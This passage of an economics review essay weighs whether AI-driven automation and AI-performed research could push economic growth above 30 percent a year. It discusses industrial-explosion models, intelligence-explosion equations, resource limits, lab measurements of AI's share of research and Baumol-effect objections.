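Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about the number of AI workers is the easiest to check, because it comes down to a price. They assume that output depends on labour with an exponent of 0.7 and on capital with an exponent of 0.3, and that investment can buy either AI workers or ordinary capital. With no technological progress at all, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if c, the cost of an AI system that does one average worker's job, satisfies

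c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

If people save 20 percent of output, the limit is $15,000. To estimate c, Erdil and Besiroglu use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At the chip prices they used, hardware that fast cost about $15,000, so AI as efficient as the brain would barely meet the condition.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, which Carlsmith also considers possible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls well short of 30 percent. But the price of computing was halving every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in just over eight years. The figure also leaves out wear and the cost of robot bodies. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. If capital lost 30 percent of its value a year, people would have to save 40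 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have done. For computers, this is more realistic than leaving out wear, since the cost estimate is based on a chip lasting three years.

A more serious weakness is how little equipment the model gives each AI worker. To grow by 30 percent while investing 20 percent of its output, an economy must produce $1.50 a year for each dollar of capital, four and a half times the ratio in the worked example. The model reaches this ratio by putting 70 percent of investment into AI workers. At $15,000 each, they would have about $6,400 of buildings and equipment apiece, while an American worker has more than $400,000 on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. That might be enough for an AI accountant, but a robot steelworker would still need a steel mill. If AI workers needed as much equipment as people do, lowering their price would hardly raise output per unit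 of capital, because equipment would account for nearly all the cost.

### How fast industry could copy itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that robots would use the same factories and materials as the workers they replace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, sets out the calculation in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

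His data come from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. A steel mill, for instance, uses up ore, coal and electricity, and it also needs furnaces that somebody had to build. If x lists the output of every industry, then in an economy where nobody consumes anything

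x = Mx + Dx + gBx

Mx stands for the materials that industries use up, Dx for the replacement of worn-out capital, and gBx for the new capital that lets every industry grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries with the highest g. With a single industry, the equation reduces to g = Y/K − δ, which is the earlier formula with all output invested.

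Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. The table adds his assumptions one at a time and shows his continuous growth rates as annual ones.

| Assumption added | Doubling time, today's plant hours | Growth per year | Doubling time, plants running day and night | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 1.1 years | 84% | 0.8 years | 134% |
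| Robots and computing have a cost | 1.2 years | 75% | 0.9 years | 120% |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 years | 67% | 1.0 years | 101% |
| Building and installation take time | 1.5 years | 57% | 1.2 years | 80% |
| People consume part of output | 3.0 years | 26% | 2.2 years | 38% |

These rates are much higher than 3.3 percent partly because Binder's economy makes different things. Much of today's capital is houses, shops and hospitals, which do not help build factories. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1 percent of output to 17 percent and construction from 5 percent to 20 percent. The remaining capital produces output worth what it cost much sooner than average capital does, and every robot still has the equipment it needs.

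Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes mass production would cut the price of a humanoid robot to $30,000. Working almost continuously, the robot would replace $260,000 of labour a year at $30 an hour and pay for itself in six weeks. But making robots and computing free would shorten the doubling time by only about a month, because mines, mills and power stations take much longer to pay for themselves. Even if robots and computing cost ten times what Binder assumes, the economy would double in 2.1 years with plants running the hours they do today.

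Estimates based on robots alone give faster growth because they leave out the time needed to expand the rest of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how quickly robots could pay for more robots and concludes that their number might double within months. It also points out that duckweed doubles its mass in less than two days, so physics allows very fast copying. But robots, unlike duckweed, depend on industries such as steel, and the estimate covers only the early stage of a boom, before those industries have to expand too.

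In the third part of his series, Binder lowers his estimate of the whole economy's doubling time to four to eight months by letting production methods change. Factories without people would need no offices. If the economy doubled every year, a machine that lasted 30 years would be a waste, so firms would build cheaper ones that wore out sooner. The maximum growth rate that Binder calculates from American tables has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with expensive machinery. Cheap robot labour would make the older methods attractive again, so firms might return to them. Binder regards several of these gains as uncertain.

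Input-output tables have a good record over short periods. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses them for a far larger change. He also measures physical output, not GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse if machines made them all. Steel and electricity output could double every year while GDP grew more slowly. Above all, he assumes full automation. A forum user who reposted a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

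### How much people would invest

The last row of Binder's table shows how much depends on saving. At today's plant hours, consumption brings growth down to 26 percent, just short of explosive. Binder uses a standard formula for how fast an economy should grow if people weigh consumption now against consumption later:

g = (g_max − ρ) / η

Here g_max is the growth rate if everything is reinvested, ρ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. If people are not very impatient, they should invest nearly everything when η is 1 and about half when η is 2.

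No country behaves like this today. Americans put about 18 percent of GDP into private investment, though they would have more reason to save if capital paid for itself in a year or two. Trammell and Korinek note that saving could rise or fall. Income would shift from workers to owners of capital, who save more, but much of that capital might belong to retired people who want to spend. Binder expects competition to push reinvestment up, since a country that reinvested everything would, after two years, have twice the output of a rival that started out equal but reinvested only half. That argument is strongest for governments in an arms race and weaker for households, which can choose to spend their wealth instead.

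### From today's economy to an automated one

The growth rates in Binder's table apply once the economy has been rebuilt around heavy industry. In the second part of the series, he calculates the quickest way for the present American economy to get there without anyone's consumption falling. He tracks the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

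Suppose people invest half of output, new capital takes six months to come into use, and plants run day and night. Utilities then double their output in 4.3 years, growing an average of 17.5 percent a year, and double it again in the next 2.3 years, at 35 percent a year. If people instead invest 30 percent of output and new capital takes a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, and growth averages less than 15 percent a year over the decade. So even in Binder's model, explosive growth would start several years after full automation, and modest changes in his assumptions could delay it much longer.

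Manufacturers would also have to build the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was doubling every eight years.

Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI looked at past emergencies to see how much faster production might grow. During the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But governments achieved this by taking factories and workers from other uses, which an entire economy cannot do.

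Factories and gearboxes would cause the main delays. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precise gearboxes at their joints, and the world makes only enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. These figures assume that people still do the building. Robots that helped to make robots could speed up production after the first few waves.

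Even then, growth might not be explosive. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes a robot population that sustains itself from one that keeps growing. Robots might replace themselves faster than they wear out, but their number might still level off if production becomes harder as they multiply.

Advanced chip plants may be harder to multiply than robot factories. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, if software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, it could match the American workforce of 165 million in about three and a half years. A commenter on Binder's first post doubted that the most advanced plants could keep up this pace for long, because they are so complex and firms must order equipment so far ahead. Binder replied that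 chips make up little of the capital an automated economy would need, but admitted that he had not examined the question in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chipmaking into a broader industry.

### Land, energy and materials

Investment cannot increase the amount of land. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. If the share stays at 5 percent, each doubling of capital lowers output per unit of capital by only 3.4 percent, which better technology could offset. In their model, the long-run growth rate equals growth in total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the combined income share of the inputs that people cannot accumulate. Today those inputs are mainly labour and land, which receive about two thirds of income, so TFP growth of 1 percent a year supports output growth of 1.5 percent. If land were the only such input and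 received 5 percent of income, the same TFP growth would support output growth of 20 percent a year.

The economy might take a very long time to reach that rate. With the saving and depreciation rates in the worked example, and output per unit of capital starting at one third, growth would take about 80 years to reach 10 percent. A fast start still requires capital that pays for itself much sooner than today's does. And if land proved hard to replace with machines, its share of income would rise as machines multiplied, and growth would eventually stop.

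Energy leaves more room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the possible increase from solar power on Earth at about 3,000-fold, and Trammell and Korinek's figures imply more than 5,000-fold. These differences have little effect on the timing, because energy use growing by 30 percent a year would rise 1,000-fold in 26 years and 5,000-fold in 32. Land would run out sooner. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and if it expanded in step with output, it would cover the whole area in 16 years. Taller buildings and more efficient machines would extend these periods, but even without them, none of the limits would prevent a decade of explosive growth.

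Some materials could run short within that decade. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil, and an economy growing 30 percent a year quadruples in a little over five years. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries could still double in about a year and a half if people reinvested everything, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels at today's costs. The solar figure is optimistic because it assumes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

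Copper is the most worrying metal. A tenfold larger economy, which 30 percent growth would produce in less than nine years, would need more than 5 billion tonnes of copper in total. Geologists estimate that all the copper resources on Earth, including undiscovered deposits, amount to 5 to 6 billion tonnes. As ores got poorer, they would approach the point where copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it from there might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier, and neither aluminium nor iron is likely to run short.

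*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) rejects explosive growth altogether. It argues that people use machines more as they become more efficient, so total energy use still rises, and that faster growth would consume more materials and damage the environment more. The efficiency argument does not change the figures for sunlight, which already assume that energy use grows as fast as output. The environmental objection is more serious. Coal could power several more doublings, but Binder himself writes that burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. People might have to slow growth to protect the environment long before they ran out of energy or land.

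## The case for 30 percent growth: AI that does research

Robots that build more robots could make the economy grow quickly with the technology people already have. AI might also speed up the discovery of new technology by doing research, which until recently only people could do. Anyone with enough computers could then add more AI researchers, and each improvement in AI would make all of them better at finding the next one.

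### How research produces growth

Semi-endogenous growth models describe research with a single equation:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and R is the research input, for example the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much technology growth speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes technology grow twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. At 0.5, doubling their number speeds up growth by only 41 percent.

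The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time technology doubles, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate they did before.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, and technology starts out growing by 1 percent a year. If the number of researchers never changes, growth falls to half a percent after 33 years, when technology is only 26 percent better than at the start. To keep growth steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which gives

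long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

With these values, technology can keep growing by 1 percent a year only if the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year. A country can manage that for a while by moving people into research from other jobs, but eventually it needs a growing population.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that this theory explains both ancient and recent growth relatively well, although good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get.

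### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). They divided the growth rate of technology by the research effort behind it and found that this ratio, research productivity, was falling almost everywhere they looked. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth, and research productivity halved about every 13 years.

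These declines do not rule out acceleration, because λ/β varies widely between fields. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 percent a year and transistor counts by about 35 percent (both continuous rates), so λ/β was about 5, compared with about a third for the whole economy. Both figures are somewhat too high, because Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as researchers.

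### When better software does its own research

Now suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and let A measure how good that software is. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with kA, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the extra researchers now multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though machines do all the work. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, so the dividing line is r = 1.

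*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works out a case above the line. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that AI itself causes. The paper sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as better software has recently taken to double the efficiency of training AI models. The table compares this case with two others that differ only in λ.

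| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 3.4 years |
| 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 131% | 12.5 years |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better. By then, progress in the first case is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so work that would have taken a year takes about five weeks. In the last case, progress has slowed to less than a tenth of its starting pace.

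The speed depends on the difference between λ and β, not only on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. Halving both λ and β would leave r at 1.39, but a tenfold acceleration would take 32 months instead of 17.

Progress might also jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. The 17-month calculation doesn't include this jump.

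### Which side of the line AI software is on

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated it in three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1. But the data are so limited that two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38, so the slow case in the table is compatible with some of the evidence.

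The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. AI companies added computing power and researchers at the same time, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. That would make r look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements after a model's main training, which would make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, and the result depends on where they drew the subfield's boundaries.

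Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a different question: whether today's AI, which still works alongside people, already improves research enough for progress to accelerate without more researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

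They put the first number at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to research have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. On that scale the third number is about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

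Anthropic's staff reported that an AI model made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was close to zero. That works out to a compound gain of at most about 9 percent a point. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think each point is becoming more valuable. They conclude that progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration but might soon.

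### Research sectors that speed each other up

AI software does not have to pass this test alone, because better software helps engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the semi-endogenous model to a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

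The network contains two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector speed up research in another, which in turn helps the first. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and people spend part of the extra output on more research. Growth accelerates if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A made-up example with two sectors shows how this can happen even when neither sector could accelerate alone. Suppose each 1 percent of growth in software can sustain 0.8 percent growth in software and 0.4 percent in chips, while each 1 percent of growth in chips can sustain 0.5 percent in chips and 0.4 percent in software. If software is growing by 10 percent and chips aren't growing, software can sustain only 8 percent, so it slows down. Chips alone would slow down even faster. But if chips are growing by 7 percent at the same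 time, software can sustain 8 + 2.8 = 10.8 percent and chips can sustain 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 percent, so both speed up.

The general condition for accelerating growth applies to any number of sectors. For each pair of quantities, such as software quality and the stock of chips, economists estimate how much a 1 percent rise in one increases the yearly additions to the other. They arrange these percentages in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the sectors together reinforce their own growth. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

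Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI and find that three effects must add up to more than 1: the software loop, the extra computing power and data for training that higher output pays for, and the extra computing power for research. The last two depend on how much output rises when AI becomes more capable. If output does not rise, only the software loop is left. Output can mean GDP or the revenue of a single AI company, which can buy more chips as its sales grow even if the wider economy has barely changed.

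In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research, but automation in other sectors reaches only 5 percent. The model produces a singularity, meaning infinite output at a finite date, within six years. Growth would pass 30 percent a year before that date, if the model still held.

They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress and describe it as simple. It assumes full automation of software research, so it does not forecast a singularity six years from now. Because it uses past trends, it also assumes that adding vast numbers of AI researchers will affect research in the same way as adding much smaller numbers of people did, when those people had more computing power every year. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

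The 5 percent matters because AI could become much better at those tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 1, AI that becomes 1,000 times more productive at 5 percent of them raises total research effort by 41 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same improvement adds only 5 percent, because the remaining tasks hold research back. At that elasticity, even automating 90 percent of the tasks could raise research effort at most tenfold. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation keeps spreading to new tasks quickly enough, but they do not show that it will.

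Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, estimates that once AI research is automated, the software loop has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The chance is about 65 percent for AI that improves chip technology and 80 percent for AI that expands chip production. The loops that involve physical production take longer, though, because companies must build factories before they can use new chips. These estimates don't independently support the simulation, because they rest on mathematical work by two of its authors. Davidson and Korinek also contributed to the paper by Chan and colleagues.

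### Experiments, data and equipment

Researchers also need ways to test their ideas. Benjamin Jones gives the example of particle physicists who have to wait for a larger collider. A million AI physicists could propose new theories in an afternoon, but if the existing collider could not test them, most of those physicists would add little. The present collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, took 14 years from approval to first beam. Faster thinking alone would not shorten the construction, though robots might.

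AI research needs data centres to run experiments, much as particle physics needs colliders. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training of its released models. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. It might if small experiments can reliably predict what will work at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues say the existing evidence is not enough to tell which is true.

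Some past improvements also worked only because computing power was growing. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. If most good ideas are like this, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements they could use. But people may have found such ideas because they expected more chips every year and looked for ways to use them. Researchers who expected no more chips might have looked for different ideas.

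Training a leading model can also take three months or more, while in the fast case above the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months and the ninth takes 16 days. From the third doubling on, software would have to improve without a full new training run each time. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods can shorten the training, but nobody knows how much either can help.

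Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI companies have partly solved this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that a computer confirms are right. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI system can change some code, run it and see whether it is faster. The method is less suited to biology, where answers often come from slow and expensive experiments.

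Finally, AI may improve some parts of its software much more than others. Suppose a model needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI cuts the computing power one of them needs to almost nothing, the model still needs about half the original total, so its efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts for this reason, accelerating for a time and then slowing until AI can improve the other process too.

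### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports that Claude at least collaborated with staff on more than 90 percent of the work. Claude did none of the work entirely without people.

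To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so an Anthropic product was rating its own role. Even if the ratings are right and AI leads a quarter of the work, it may not produce a quarter of the progress, because a few decisions about what to try may matter more than thousands of routine tasks.

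OpenAI's agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

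The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because computing power and the hardest tasks to automate will become the main bottlenecks.

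Outside tests also show rapid improvement in models' research abilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, find that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much AI progress speeds up when AI researchers work faster. Anthropic staff reported that using the Claude model Mythos made them four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold if the staff were right. Redwood Research rejects this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough.

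A simple calculation gives an answer between the two but much closer to Redwood's. Researchers' pay has been about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If the pace of progress therefore depends on the cube root of labour productivity, labour has to become eight times as productive for progress to be twice as fast, and a fourfold gain would make it 59 percent faster. This assumes that companies divide their spending sensibly between people and chips, and that one can still substitute for the other when AI labour becomes very abundant.

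### From faster AI research to faster GDP growth

AI research could accelerate greatly without much effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. The software loop requires only the narrow ones. An AI system might keep improving at programming and mathematics, where it can check its answers quickly, but remain a poor nurse or site manager. For output to accelerate too, progress in algorithms has to keep improving the broad abilities. That may eventually happen, for example if a narrow AI system discovers a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

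AI that could do research in every field might not be enough by itself to produce 30 percent growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the economic transformation that full automation of production would bring, but might not cause it alone. If people still did most of the work of making things, all the extra growth would have to come from better technology. If labor and capital kept their current shares of income, output growth of 30 percent a year would require total factor productivity to grow about 20 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent now.

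According to the idea-production equation, if λ is 1, research input would first have to rise 20-fold to bring productivity growth from 1 to 20 percent. To keep productivity growth at 20 percent, research input would then have to grow by 60 percent a year, if λ/β is a third, as in the past. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers might. The world's total AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months, or growing by about 230 percent a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

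Laboratories, test sites and clinical trials would be much harder to expand at that pace. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. In the Anthropic Institute's economic model, faster innovation also has only a small effect on growth. New inventions raise output only after firms use them, so a better engine adds little to GDP until a factory has the tools to build it and customers have replaced their old engines.

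## The case against: tasks that AI cannot speed up

Economists who doubt that growth will reach 30 percent a year often accept that AI may become extremely capable. But a car, a meal or a hip operation takes many different tasks. If AI speeds up only some of them, these economists argue, the slow ones will eventually limit how fast the economy grows and account for most of its spending.

### The Baumol effect

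Suppose barbers and factory workers earn the same wage, and better machines then let each factory worker produce twice as much. Factories can afford to pay more, so barbershops have to raise pay too or lose their barbers to the factories. But a barber still gives the same number of haircuts in a day. Haircuts become expensive compared with factory goods, and because people still want them, they take a growing share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, or cost disease.

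The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Take an economy that spends half its money on goods and half on care, with a σ of 0.5 between them. Machines then make four times as many goods, while the amount of care stays the same. The price of goods relative to care has to fall by 94 percent before people will buy them all. Goods then take only a fifth of spending, and total output has risen by 60 percent. A second fourfold increase in goods adds 18 percent to output and a third adds less than 5 percent, because goods take an ever smaller share of spending.

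Benjamin Jones based much of his objection to Davidson's report on this pattern. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Farming once made up about half of GDP, so a 10 percent rise in farm output would have raised GDP by about 5 percent. Farming now makes up about 2 percent, so the same rise adds only about 0.2 percent.

Computing has improved even faster, with the number of calculations a dollar buys growing by more than 30 percent a year. Nearly every industry uses computers, yet American productivity growth seems, if anything, to have slowed. Jones's third example is travel. A self-driving car replaces the driver but doesn't get the passenger there any sooner, and putting more cars on the road may slow everyone down. For travel to become 30 percent more productive every year, engineers would have to keep inventing faster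 ways to move people.

Corn and computing are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because they show what happened when machines improved at some tasks and people still did the rest. AI might take over the rest. Jones's examples of services that are hard to improve include fixing a broken window, which has stayed expensive largely because a person has to do it. Travel is a harder case because it is limited by speed and road space, but a passenger who does not have to drive can work or sleep on the way.

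### Weak links

Chad Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains where the idea comes from. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened its O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of its booster rockets. The flight would have failed even if everything else on the shuttle had worked perfectly. Partly inspired by the accident, Michael Kremer built a model of economic development in which one badly done task can spoil the value of all the others.

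In his 2026 essay, Chad Jones uses weak links to explain why a very powerful technology might raise growth only slowly. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will make growth accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that harm could come sooner than the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

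### Why steady automation gives steady growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones put the argument into mathematics in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), the paper that Benjamin and Chad Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion. Machines do a share β of all tasks, and people do the remaining 1 − β. Every task is necessary, and σ between tasks is below 1. If each machine or worker produces one unit of whatever task it does, output is

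Y = [(BK)^((σ−1)/σ) + (CL)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

with B = β^(−1/(1−σ)) and C = (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ))

When machines take over another task, C rises because the same number of workers cover fewer tasks, and B falls because the same machines cover more. With σ at 0.5, C quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves.

If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, C grows at a constant rate of x/(1 − σ). Output per person can grow at that rate too, provided people keep investing. If x is 1.7 percent and σ is 0.3, the rate is 2.4 percent a year. Automation can therefore take over most of the tasks people once did over the course of a century while growth stays close to 2 percent, which is roughly what happened in the United States. Growth accelerates only if x rises.

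The same reasoning applies to research. AI could in principle replace people in finding new ideas and cause a singularity, but as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the 2019 paper, growth remains limited by whatever is hard to improve. In Aghion and his co-authors' model, explosive growth is still possible if machines take over every task in both production and research.

### The gain from infinite productivity

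The model also gives a limit on what AI can add if it never goes beyond a fixed set of tasks. Start with an economy that produces one unit of every task. AI then raises the quantity of a share s of the tasks to q, and the others stay as they were:

Y = [s × q^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Because σ is below 1, the exponent on q is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as q grows. With infinite productivity in AI's tasks, only the second term remains, and output rises by a factor of

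(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

This assumes that the people and equipment AI replaces then do nothing. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs as before. The gain grows by the same factor and becomes

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table applies both formulas to an economy in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks. The last two columns show how long output could grow by 30 percent a year before the gain ran out.

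| σ | Output if inputs stay put (before = 1) | Output if inputs move (before = 1) | Years of 30% growth, inputs stay put | Years of 30% growth, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 | 5.3 | 7.9 |

### A 50 percent gain or a fourfold one

Benjamin Jones told Davidson that even if AI became infinitely productive at half the tasks in the economy, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson replied that income would rise fourfold under the standard value of 2/3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. His arithmetic is right if inputs don't move between tasks.

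Jones said he had used "the usual bottleneck parameter" but did not give its value. The first formula gives 50 percent only if σ is about 0.37. He may instead have set σ to 1/2 and used a common approximation for the gain, s × σ/(1 − σ). This gives 50 percent, but it is accurate only when s is small, and the exact answer is 100 percent. Or he may have meant half of the work people do, which earns about a third of GDP. With s at one third and σ at 1/2, the exact formula gives 50 percent.

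If workers can change jobs, the gain is more than 50 percent for every value of σ. A delivery driver who spends half of each day on paperwork can make twice as many deliveries if AI does the paperwork. Nothing else can substitute for driving in this example, so σ is zero, its lowest possible value, and output still doubles.

Research on σ supports Jones more than Davidson. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Chris Tonetti cite a survey of many earlier estimates that favours 0.3 for substitution between capital and labour, and newer papers that find between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these figures, because some of the substitution that economists observe comes from firms giving machines new tasks. Davidson's 2/3 is therefore near the top of the range. But all these estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and machine prices, and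 nobody knows whether they would hold if half of all tasks became free.

The two men also disagreed about timing. Davidson expected large gains before Baumol effects "really kick in", while Jones saw no reason for any delay, since prices fall as soon as quantities rise. In the example of goods and care, the price does fall at once, as Jones said. But output rises by 60 percent as it falls, and most of the total gain comes from the first few improvements.

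### How quickly the gain arrives

A limited gain can still produce explosive growth for a while if it comes quickly. If output rises fourfold over five years, growth averages 32 percent a year. If the same rise takes 20 years, growth averages 7 percent. A doubling of output works out to 15 percent a year over five years, or 3.5 percent a year over 20.

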